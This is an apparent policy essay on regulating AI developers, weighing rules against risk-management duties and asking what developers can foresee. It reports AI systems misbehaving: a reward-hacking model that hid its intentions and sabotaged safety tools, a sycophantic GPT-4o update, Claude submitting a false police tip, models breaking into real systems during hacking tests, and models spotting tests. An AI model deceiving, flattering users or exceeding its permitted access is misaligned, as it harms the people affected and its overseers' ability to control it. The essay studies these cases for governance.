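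### What detailed rules do well

A regulator that specifies a precaution only has to check that the company took it. According to the National Academies, the American offshore regulator has about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 facilities. Working from a checklist allows them to carry out over 20,000 inspections a year, often visiting several facilities in a day. Smaller gas companies with few engineers tended to prefer rules that specify precautions, since they could see exactly what they had to do.

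Detailed rules work well when the regulator understands both the problem and the remedy. A low-voltage electric current prevents corrosion in buried steel pipes under a wide range of conditions, so American and Canadian regulators require pipeline companies to apply one. A few AI hazards may be similar. Coglianese and Crum suggest that a regulation might require a chatbot to give crisis hotline information when a user asks for instructions on self-harm. A developer could obey that rule without knowing anything about its customers.

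When the cause is more complicated, a simple rule may do little good or even make things worse. Coglianese and Crum consider a ban on using any data about race in AI systems. A model could still learn to discriminate by using postcodes, because race and address are often related. The ban could also stop the developer from using the data it needs to detect this discrimination.

Detailed rules also go out of date. American regulators often base their rules on standards written by industry, but they ordinarily have to amend the regulation before companies must follow a newer version of the standard. Companies may also do only what the rule requires. A developer that must ask 30,000 specified dosing questions has no legal reason to add another, even if nurses begin asking about a new drug.

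### Starting with principles and adding rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments change the form of safety duties as knowledge improves. It covers frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. A law could state a broad principle, such as that these systems "should be safe and secure", or a specific rule, such as that developers must fine-tune their models using human feedback. Principles adapt more easily to new circumstances, while rules give developers more certainty and cost less to enforce. Most requirements fall between the two, and Schuett and colleagues think the right amount of detail can differ between requirements.

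They would begin mainly with principles, though some requirements could be specific from the start. Regulators and outside experts would closely watch how developers applied the principles, and governments would urgently build up the staff and skills to do this. Over time, the law would probably come to rely more on rules. They base this advice on seven assumptions, and accept that someone who rejects them might prefer more rules at the outset:

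- the risks change quickly and nobody understands them well
- many safety practices are still new
- developers are in the best position to improve those practices
- developers' interests differ from the public's
- regulators have limited expertise and information
- regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules
- frontier developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires

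The assumptions about developers' interests and regulators' expertise are in tension. If developers' interests differ from the public's, someone has to check how developers interpret a principle, and a regulator without much expertise will do this badly. The plan therefore needs skilled regulators most at the beginning, when they are scarcest. A government that enacted the principles but never hired skilled staff would end up with something close to self-regulation.

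American pipeline regulation has followed roughly this path. About 20 years before the National Academies' study, the regulator began requiring companies to manage the condition of their pipes, but left them a lot of freedom in how to do it. It later made the requirements more detailed, partly because companies found them ambiguous and some had poor safety records. The regulator also struggled to hire and keep inspectors with the right skills, partly because private companies paid more. The gap between private and government pay is probably even wider in AI.

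British and Norwegian offshore regulators kept detail in their rules to a minimum because they worried that companies would take less responsibility for safety if the regulator told them exactly what to do. The regulators could do this because they had relatively large expert staffs and fewer than 500 facilities to oversee. There are far fewer frontier developers than oil platforms, so a government might manage similar oversight with a modest number of experts, if it could recruit them.

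### Why varied uses favour risk management

Coglianese and Crum compare a foundation model to a Swiss army knife. Governments and other organisations regulate knives mostly by where and how people use them. Airport rules ban them from aircraft cabins, and hospitals count scalpels so that nobody leaves one inside a patient. Neither rule would make sense in a kitchen. A foundation model has many more uses than a knife, and Coglianese and Crum argue that most of the usual ways of regulating therefore don't work for it.

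To write adequate prescriptive rules, a regulator would have to foresee how a model will be used and what harms might follow, but what models can do often surprises even their developers. Models also differ in design and training. Small changes in the data or hardware can alter a model's behaviour, and training can be so complex that nobody can reproduce a model exactly. Coglianese and Crum conclude that no regulator could realistically specify how to build a model.

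Performance standards are hard to use because someone has to define each harm in advance and find a way to monitor it. Liability avoids this problem, but it applies only after the harm has happened. The victim may also struggle to show which company in the deployment chain caused the harm, or that a reasonable developer would have foreseen behaviour that makes no sense to people. Coglianese and Crum would keep liability as part of a larger system.

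These arguments are strongest against rules on how to build a model or how accurate it must be across all tasks. They are much weaker against rules on matters that vary little with how the model is used, such as protecting its weights from theft or reporting serious accidents. Coglianese and Crum leave room for such targeted rules but think those rules alone would miss too much.

They therefore favour a risk-management duty, which they consider arguably the only form of regulation that can handle so many uses. The developer would gather information about how people are likely to use its model and write a plan for dealing with the risks. The plan would name specific procedures, such as *red teaming*, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer would then carry out the plan, check the results and revise the plan. Users would have a way to report problems, and regulators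 or independent auditors would inspect the plan and how well the developer followed it. They compare this duty to a dog's leash, which allows some freedom but works only while somebody holds it.

In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Coglianese and Lazer used examples from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection to work out when risk-management duties make sense. These duties suit industries in which companies differ greatly and regulators cannot easily monitor results, because each company knows its own operations better than any official could.

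But the surprises that make it hard to write rules for foundation models also make it hard to write a good plan, because a developer's plan will leave out any use it does not expect. Coglianese and Crum reply that developers can still foresee a broad range of uses, might use AI to predict more, and would have to update their plans as they learned. This is a good answer for problems that appear gradually, in many small incidents, but a weaker one for a harm that is catastrophic the first time it happens.

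### Results in other industries

During the 1990s, 14 American states began requiring factories to plan how they would reduce toxic chemicals. The laws required each factory to review its production processes but let it set its own goals and procedures. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared about 31,000 factories and found that emissions of toxic chemicals fell further at those with a planning duty. These factories were also more likely to cut pollution at its source. Bennear estimated the extra reduction at nearly 60,000 pounds (about 27 tonnes) compared with similar factories elsewhere, according to Coglianese and Nash in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*.

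Coglianese and Nash explain why a duty to plan had this effect even though companies could already have planned voluntarily. Looking for improvements costs money, so companies may not do it even when some of the improvements would pay for themselves. Once the law makes them look, they have good reason to carry out the profitable ones.

This also suggests a limit to planning. If a developer's tests find a fault that is expensive to repair, and the injured patients are unlikely to sue, the developer has little financial reason to repair it. The law would have to require the repair as well as the testing, or make the developer pay for the injuries. Many participants at the conference that Coglianese and Nash describe similarly thought that the largest environmental improvements needed big investments, which planning alone was unlikely to produce.

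Coglianese and Nash report three other studies and describe the overall results as ranging from clearly positive to nonexistent. For example, metal-finishing companies that joined a government programme had made many of their improvements before it began. But that programme was voluntary, so it is weaker evidence about a legal duty than Bennear's study.

Food safety provides another test. In 2001 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a rule that required juice producers to identify the points where contamination could occur and control them. *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP* (Minor and Parrett, 2017) estimates, using data from 1998 to 2008, that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year and that its benefits compared well with its cost.

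That is far below the forecast of at least 6,000 a year in the government's announcement of the rule. The announcement also put the total number of juice-related illnesses at 16,000 to 48,000 a year (FDA 2001). The forecast is probably not comparable with Minor and Parrett's figure, because they used recorded illnesses and outbreaks, and many people who get food poisoning never report it.

Besides requiring a plan, the juice rule also set a measured standard. Just Food, a trade publication, reported at the time that producers had to cut the numbers of the most resistant germs 100,000-fold, which in practice meant pasteurising the juice or doing something equivalent. The result therefore supports combining a planning duty with a measured standard, but it doesn't show how well the plan would have worked alone. Regulators could set that standard because they knew how to measure and kill germs.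 They have no comparable measure of the general safety of a foundation model.

Planning duties that work at first may lose their effect. The National Academies, citing Bennear's study among others, report that changes in behaviour can be hard to sustain as planning becomes a paperwork exercise at some companies. A new duty may make managers think about problems they had ignored, but keeping them interested is harder once they have solved the easy ones. If the same happened in AI, a developer's first risk assessment might be its best, even as its models became more capable.

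### Paperwork without safety

People in the offshore oil industry use the term "pencil-whipping" for filling in safety documents that have little to do with what workers do. A developer could do the same by writing a long assessment and then releasing the model it had already decided to release. Companies may also avoid the duty altogether. The National Academies describe small chemical firms that stored hazardous materials off-site to stay below the threshold for a planning rule. Some of the materials ended up in unsafe conditions, so the rule increased the risk at those firms.

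The paperwork also takes time and money. One participant at the conference that Coglianese and Nash describe guessed that a federal rule on chemical accidents took close to 100,000 hours of managers' time a year and cost tens of millions of dollars. If the rule applied to about 15,000 plants, the number in a study of chemical accidents at the same conference, that is less than seven hours per plant a year. This seems a modest burden, provided the plans were thorough enough to prevent some explosions.

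Regulators can reduce pencil-whipping (completing paperwork for work that wasn't done) by checking what companies do as well as what they write. British offshore inspectors spend days on a platform talking to workers and watching them. An AI regulator could choose one risk from a developer's plan and ask for the original test results, the change the developer made and the results after the change. It could then run the test itself. A developer that had only written a plan would have trouble producing this evidence.

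It is still difficult to show that a planning duty prevents disasters. Major accidents are rare, so several years without one may mean that the duty worked or that the industry was lucky. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment* reports that claims about the merits of different forms of regulation are too often anecdotal, and that systematic research on which form works where is lacking. The evidence from factories and juice producers is encouraging, but it concerns frequent harms that regulators could count, so it provides much less support for relying on risk management to prevent a rare catastrophe.

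### Proportionality and practicability

A single legal accuracy limit for a foundation model will be stricter than some uses need and too lax for others. Detailed rules have a similar problem when they require the same precaution from everyone. A risk-management duty can require more work where the danger is greater, but the developer first judges how much is enough and has a financial interest in the answer.

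Planning also has fixed costs, which burden small organisations most. When the American pipeline regulator extended its planning requirements to local gas networks, many of the small companies running them complained that they lacked the staff. The regulator helped develop software to make planning easier. A large AI company would have enough staff, but a university that fine-tunes an open model might need similar help.

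Whether a duty is practicable also depends on the regulator. Detailed rules are usually the easiest to check, while checking a measured standard may require hundreds of thousands of test questions. A large developer can carry out risk-management duties, but they demand a lot of whoever has to judge its plans. Canada's pipeline regulator told the National Academies that, with its existing staff, it could need nearly a year to audit one company's management systems.

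### When the developer did not foresee the risk

The duties differ most when something happens that the developer did not expect. Suppose a model answers dosing questions well in English, but in a country that writes decimals with a comma, it sometimes reads "2,5 milligrams" as 25. The developer never thought of this error, and some hospitals there have begun using the model.

| Duty | Before anybody notices the error | After hospitals report it |
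|---|---|---|
| Accuracy limit, tested with fixed questions | No breach if none of the questions uses a comma | No breach until the regulator changes the questions |
| Accuracy limit, checked on real answers | A breach if the errors push the rate above the limit | The developer must bring the rate down |
| Detailed rules | No breach unless a rule covers number formats | No change until the regulator writes a new rule |
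| Risk-management duty | A breach if a careful search would have found the error | The developer must investigate, act and revise its plan |
| General duty of reasonable care | A breach if a careful developer would have found and prevented the error | Doing nothing becomes much harder to defend |

A limit checked on real answers is the only duty in the table that applies whether or not anybody could have foreseen the error. In that respect it resembles strict liability. It gives developers a reason to look for unexpected problems, but it may also punish those that did everything a careful developer could. Testing the same limit with fixed questions could miss the error completely, so a law that sets an outcome must also specify where and how to measure it.

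Under the risk-management duty, whether the developer is in breach depends on how carefully it should have searched for errors. Many countries use decimal commas, so a regulator could fairly say that a company selling its model in those countries should have tested them. If the error had come from something no careful developer would have considered, missing it would not have breached the duty, but the developer would still have to respond once it found out. This helps only if hospitals can easily report errors and someone at the developer reads the reports.

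After a few such reports, the regulator would understand the problem well enough to make every developer test decimal commas before release, including developers that had never heard of the problem. Offshore regulators combine duties in much this way, with detailed rules for hazards they understand and planning duties for the rest.

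## How much developers can foresee before release

The decimal-comma error looks obvious in hindsight. To decide whether a careful developer should have expected it, a regulator would have to ask separately whether the developer could foresee four things: that its model would be able to answer dosing questions (a capability), that hospitals would ask it to (a use), that it would sometimes misread a number (a type of failure), and that a certain hospital would give a certain patient 25 milligrams as a result (a particular path to harm). Developers can foresee some of these much better than others, so a general claim that AI is or isn't foreseeable doesn't help a court much.

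### Capabilities

A language model's average performance improves along a smooth curve as its developer adds training data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Developers can therefore forecast a large model's average performance from the results of smaller ones. Specific skills improve less predictably, as Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. Versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. A version with 13 billion parameters was correct 8% of the time, and one with 175 billion was correct 80% of the time. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than the conditions on a given day.

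That evidence is now old, and it concerns what a developer can predict before *training* a model. A duty to test before *release* applies when the developer has the finished model and can test its arithmetic directly. A surprising capability then causes trouble mainly if the developer doesn't think to test for it, or if its tests miss it.

Ganguli and colleagues illustrated the first problem by asking language models to predict which criminal defendants would reoffend, using records of more than 7,000 people arrested in a Florida county. They think nobody should use a language model for this, but they chose the task because a model could develop a harmful ability unnoticed, even if nobody had built it for that purpose.

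The second problem can arise when users find a better way to prompt a model. According to Bengio and colleagues, models became much better at adding large numbers when prompted to work step by step. A developer that tested its model before this discovery would have underestimated what the model could do. Models can also perform worse in tests than outside them, and they increasingly detect when they are being tested.

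Forecasts made before training are still unreliable. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that researchers could not reliably predict when specific capabilities would appear. They reported a steady trend in software engineering, where AI agents succeeded about 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert 30 minutes, and the length of these tasks had doubled roughly every seven months. On that trend, agents would reach eight-hour tasks after four more doublings, or about 28 months. By December 2026, leading models often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. "Often" may mean less than 80% of the time, but progress still seems to have been faster than the trend, and a developer that had timed its safeguards by the trend would have been late.

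A developer can take precautions without knowing for certain what its model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies foresaw that the models might have this capability and took precautions, which is about as much as a duty of reasonable care could require.

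### Uses

Developers can foresee broad groups of uses, but they are often wrong about how popular each will be. One early surprise came from AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game whose makers had fine-tuned GPT-3. Ganguli and colleagues describe how players found that the right inputs could get the game to discuss any topic, which gave them access to nearly all of GPT-3's uses when the application provider had planned for only one.

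In September 2025, OpenAI published a study of more than a million consumer ChatGPT conversations. Nearly 80% were for practical guidance, looking for information or writing, which would have surprised few people. It was harder to predict that messages unrelated to work would grow from 53% of the total in June 2024 to more than 70% a year later.

Only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, but users were sending about 18 billion messages a week, so roughly 340 million were of this kind. If the model gave dangerous personal advice at a hypothetical rate of once in 100,000 such messages, it would do so about 3,400 times a week. A developer that looked only at percentages before release might reasonably, but mistakenly, have given this use a low priority.

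OpenAI seems to have made roughly this mistake. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company writes that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. OpenAI could have foreseen that some people would ask a fluent, patient chatbot about their troubles, but it needed usage data to learn how many did.

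Usage data has gaps as well. A log contains what somebody typed, but not what they did next or whether a pharmacist checked the answer. The ChatGPT study also left out products that other companies build on OpenAI's models, such as a hospital's medicines assistant. Still, once a company publishes such figures, its competitors can use them too, so a developer releasing its first chatbot today would struggle to argue that it did not expect users to confide in it.

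### Types of failure

Developers know that language models state falsehoods and that users can sometimes talk them into giving dangerous instructions. For failures like these, developers mainly need to know how often they will happen. Very rare failures take many tests to measure. By the rule of three, a developer needs about three million independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million. Failures that rare still matter because a popular chatbot may answer billions of questions a day.

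In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast rare failures from much smaller tests. Most of them worked at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. An ordinary test asks the model each question once and records a pass or a fail. The researchers instead estimated the probability that each question would produce a bad answer, for example by asking it hundreds of times. A question that goes wrong once in 1,000 attempts would usually pass an ordinary test, but their method records it as a small risk. They then measured how much the highest of these probabilities rose as they added questions.

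Let Q(n) be the failure probability of the riskiest question a developer would expect to find among n questions. The method assumes that, for large n, −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. The first two rows of the table are invented test results for a medicines assistant. From the first row to the second, −ln Q falls to 0.75 of its earlier value, and the other rows continue the pattern.

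| Number of questions | −ln Q | How often the riskiest question goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 1 time in 10,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 1 time in 1,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 1 time in 178 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 1 time in 49 |

A developer with these results would expect 100,000 real questions to include one that the model gets wrong about 2% of the time, although it got no test question wrong nearly that often. Jones and colleagues fitted the pattern to the ten riskiest questions in each test, so a few unusual questions could distort a forecast.

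They tried the method on requests for help in making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 computer-written requests for each. When they forecast the risk among 90,000 requests from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, but some others were badly wrong. Across all the test sizes, the average error in forecasting the riskiest request was a factor of about 50 on a logarithmic scale, though the probabilities involved were small. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a developer feel safe. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

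*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, a 2026 paper on the same problem, used 30% of a set of 7,725 prompts to predict the risk in the rest, and the predictions were reliable. However, the set consisted of 309 questions, each worded 25 ways. Unless the researchers kept all the wordings of a question together when they split the set, nearly every "unseen" prompt was a rewording of one in the sample.

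These methods help a developer decide whether a known failure is rare enough, but they don't help with questions it didn't think to ask. Jones and colleagues assumed that users would ask the same sort of questions as the testers, and they acknowledge that attackers adapt and that people put models to new uses. A developer that tested only doses written with decimal points could forecast its dosing errors accurately for Britain but be wrong about Germany, where people write decimals with commas.

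A developer also cannot forecast a failure it has not thought of, and some failures have appeared where nobody was looking for them. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an Anthropic experiment, published in November 2025, with a model trained on real coding exercises from the development of Claude. The experiment was about *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a task without doing what its designers intended. The model also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to do any of these things. Such experiments give developers a reason to look for wider misbehaviour whenever they find cheating on coding exercises. Before them, a careful developer might have treated such cheating as a problem only for coding.

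Small changes in tone can also cause failures. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of language models fine-tuned to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests stayed much the same. A downstream modifier trying to make an assistant friendlier could therefore make it less safe and not detect the problem with the usual tests.

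Red teams can search more freely than a fixed test allows, but Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low. A red team's results depend on who the testers are, what instructions they receive and which tools the model can use.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a failure that got through a large developer's checks is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could put people's mental health at risk.

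OpenAI's account, which it published a week later, is unusually frank about what it had checked.

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the model |
| Safety tests that could block a release | Focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's own experts | Some thought that the model "felt" slightly off |
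| Tests for sycophancy | None in the release process |

The update had scored well, but experts were uneasy about it. OpenAI released it because users in the trial had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear from user feedback and early monitoring. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

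OpenAI knew about this type of failure, though it could not have known which users would be harmed or what the model would tell them. Its staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but the company had not made their work part of the release process. One likely cause was also fairly predictable, because the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to reward answers that agree with them.

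Each change in the update had looked beneficial when OpenAI's engineers tested it separately, and the problem seems to have come from combining the changes. No developer can test every combination, but OpenAI had the combined model before release, and its experts had noticed something wrong with it.

This case also shows the problem with limiting a duty to "identified" risks. OpenAI had identified sycophancy as a general problem, but not in this update, because it had no test that could detect it there. Under Microsoft's proposed wording, OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the duty never applied. A duty to deal with reasonably foreseeable risks would have led to a more useful argument about whether a careful developer would have had such a test. Users and families have since sued OpenAI over GPT-4o, and the courts may have to decide much the same question.

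### Particular paths to harm

Developers are worst at foreseeing how a specific accident will unfold. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude models took on real websites. The models ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link shorteners to get past limits on their web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal.

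In one of these cases, on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing an automated exercise that required it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a police tip form. The model filled it in, writing that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the site gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the instructions Anthropic says it gave, which prohibited logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal data and sending anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

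Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. They knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the event. The police described this as a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip, and called it "unacceptable".

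Hardly anyone would have predicted that a model would pose as a murder witness. But Anthropic's list of prohibitions shows that it expected the model to operate strangers' websites and knew that it might do damage there. Many web pages contain forms, and some forms go to people who will act on them. Suppose that only one page in 1,000 has such a form. An agent that visits 3,000 random pages then has a 95% chance of meeting at least one, since

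1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

Anthropic could have blocked form submissions, or run the exercise on copies of the pages, without thinking of the Philadelphia police. In this sense, it could have foreseen the harm, though not how it would happen. Anthropic also could not blame a customer, because it was using the model itself.

Testing before release did not resolve the question. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, the safety document released with the model, covers its safety when it acts as an agent, its alignment and its tendency to reward hacking. One group of tests put the model in extreme situations where it could attempt a murder or frame somebody for financial crimes. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's explanation for not reporting the full results. The model often remarked that it was in a test, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there as a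 guide to real situations. Tests of this kind would probably not have covered the false tip anyway, because it came from a routine exercise.

A more serious case arose when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the hacking abilities of another model, Claude Mythos 5. The institute asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

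The failure occurred in 21% of runs. At that rate, ten runs of a sealed test would have had a 90% chance of revealing the tendency, if the model behaved the same way inside it. This test was open to the internet, so it caused the failure in the process of revealing it.

In four other incidents, testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected it to the internet and it broke into other organisations' real systems. A developer is unlikely to predict a particular configuration mistake by an outside partner, but can expect that someone will eventually make one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a scan of the company's recent internal tests found that models had used various misconfigurations, though without compromising any system outside the test environment.

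### What developers learn after release

An unforeseen harm becomes foreseeable once somebody notices it, works out what caused it and tells the people who could prevent it next time. These steps can take days or months.

| Incident | When it happened | When it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update | 24–25 April 2025 | OpenAI recognised the problem on 27 April | 2–3 days |
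| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | Anthropic told the police on 7 October | 81 days |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gains access to an outside system | January 2026 | Anthropic found it in August | About 7 months |

OpenAI had an advantage in the first case because millions of people were using the model and some of them complained, whereas nobody outside Anthropic was likely to notice a tip marked as spam.

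The search that uncovered the Opus incident, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), shows how monitoring can fail. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 records of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It had missed another set of tests with internet access, which contained the fourth incident, and came across them only while preparing records for an outside organisation. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed these and found no further incidents as serious.

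The first search failed because Anthropic looked only where it expected trouble. Monitoring can miss some of the same problems as testing before release, although a developer can search its records again. Outsiders help developers find what they missed. The fourth incident was discovered because Anthropic was about to show its records to somebody else.

Once a developer understands an incident, it can often guard against similar ones. For example, Anthropic built a program that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. After the false tip, Anthropic also cut off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. A narrower response, such as forbidding models to use police tip forms, would not have stopped the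 next model from sending a false report to a fire service or a child-protection agency.

Publishing the incident lets other companies learn from it. Before October 2026, a developer that let an agent act on random live websites might have argued that nobody expected it to impersonate a witness, but that argument would be hard to make in 2027. Courts should still judge Anthropic's conduct in July by what a careful developer knew then, though the flood experiment suggests that jurors would find this hard.

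### Whether a duty fixed at design time is enough

Microsoft wanted the law to cover the risks that developers can reasonably address during design and development. This would give developers certainty, since nobody could later add to the risks they should have considered. But it is hard to say when the design of a modern model is finished. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the next year, each involving new training. A duty that ended at the original launch would not have covered the update that made the model sycophantic.

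The law could instead renew the duty with every significant release. It would then have to define "significant", and developers may misjudge which releases qualify. OpenAI expected the April update to be fairly subtle and made no special announcement. It later concluded that there is no such thing as a small launch.

Even a renewed duty would miss changes in use. If more people start asking for personal advice, the risk grows without any change to the model. A developer that hosts its model can see this shift and can change the model's instructions or go back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did within days. Regulators can reasonably require such developers to keep monitoring their models after release, as the EU's Code of Practice does for the most capable models. Monitoring takes staff time and reduces users' privacy somewhat, but a developer can limit both effects by sampling conversations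 and removing names.

Monitoring a model after release is a poor substitute for precautions when the first accident could be a catastrophe. OpenAI could withdraw a flattering chatbot after a weekend, but once a model has given someone instructions for a biological weapon, nobody can take them back. For harms like that, developers have to rely on what they can foresee before release. This handicap is limited, because they already know the general type of harm and can test models for the relevant abilities.

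Developers that publish their models' weights also have to rely mostly on foresight. They can read public incident reports, warn users and improve the next model, but they cannot correct copies that people have already downloaded. If a law relies on monitoring for hosted models, it would therefore have to require more testing before release from developers that publish weights.

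## Who in the deployment chain can prevent which harms

A developer may foresee a harm and still be the wrong party to prevent it. Any developer can foresee that hospital staff will sometimes act on a wrong dose given by its model, but only the hospital can have a pharmacist check the dose before the patient receives it. In such cases, lawyers and economists often place the duty on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the "cheapest cost avoider" in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970).

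### The least-cost principle

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model gets one dosing answer in 10,000 wrong and each hospital that uses it asks 100,000 dosing questions a year. The developer can halve the error rate for €1 million, or each hospital can pay a pharmacist €80,000 a year to check the answers and catch 99% of the errors.

| In the first year | 500 hospitals use the model | 5 hospitals use the model |
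|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 5,000 | 50 |
| Wrong answers the developer can prevent | 2,500 | 25 |
| Developer's cost for each one | €400 | €40,000 |
| Hospital's cost for each one its pharmacist catches | about €8,100 | about €8,100 |

If 500 hospitals use the model, the developer can prevent errors far more cheaply than they can, but the reverse is true if only five use it. The developer may not know before release how many hospitals will use the model.

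Often the developer and the deployer should both act. If the developer of the widely used model halves its error rate, each hospital still gets five wrong answers a year, and a pharmacist would catch nearly all of them at a cost of about €16,200 per error caught. If a wrong dose does €20,000 of harm on average, the pharmacist is worth paying for as well. A law that placed the duty only on the party able to prevent the harm most cheaply would leave out a worthwhile precaution.

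The party that can prevent a harm cheaply also has to know about the risk. In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff revised the principle to place liability on whoever is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and to act on the comparison. In a deployment chain, the company that knows about a problem is often not the one that can fix it. The developer can retrain the model but does not know that a hospital has dropped its check. A firm that fine-tunes the model on the developer's servers may notice bad answers but be unable to repair the underlying model. A disclosure duty can help by getting information to the company that can fix the problem.

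### Measures that each party can take

| Measure | Who can take it | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping dangerous material out of the training data | Developer | Skills the model learns from other material |
| Training the model to refuse certain requests | Developer, sometimes a modifier | Users who hide their purpose |
| Hosting the model instead of publishing its weights | Developer | Misuse that the host fails to notice |
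| Suspending accounts that misuse the model | Whoever hosts the model | Copies that people run themselves |
| Limiting which records and tools the model can reach | Application provider, deployer | Wrong answers that people act on |
| Screening users | Application provider, deployer | Authorised users who mean harm |
| Having a person check the output | Deployer | Errors the person overlooks |

Several of the downstream measures are easy for deployers because they already have what they need. A hospital can limit its medicines assistant to nurses and pharmacists by using their existing logins, whereas a developer would have to verify the qualifications of strangers around the world. The hospital can also let the assistant read the drug database but not change prescriptions, so the assistant can't enter a wrong dose in a patient's record, though it may still state one.

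TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes similar advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Before connecting an AI agent to real data, an organisation should decide who owns the agent, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it. A developer can recommend these steps but cannot carry them out on a network it has never seen.

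### Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material

Only a model's developer can remove material from its training. The Chinese company Moonshot did this in October 2026, removing material related to cyberattacks before it published the weights of a new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the company wanted to avoid extending what freely available models can do. It measured the effect with an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws.

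| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| V4.1-Flash, a rival open model from DeepSeek | 85.7% |

The new training would have raised the score by 57.2 percentage points, but the removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, so the removal presumably did not affect what K3 had already learned. Much of the remaining gain probably came from better general programming, since repairing a software flaw takes many of the same skills as exploiting it. Moonshot could hardly remove those skills from a model it sells for programming.

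The difference may be small for an attacker. If real flaws were like the test tasks, and an attacker had two unrelated ones to try, the released model would succeed with at least one about 96% of the time, compared with about 99% for the version without the removal. The attacker could also download DeepSeek's model. One developer's restraint achieves more if its competitors are also restrained, which is an argument for a common rule.

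Even so, nobody further down the chain could have done what Moonshot did. A company that hosts the model can block requests for hacking tools on its own service, but it can't remove the model's hacking ability from copies that other people run.

### Companies that modify a model

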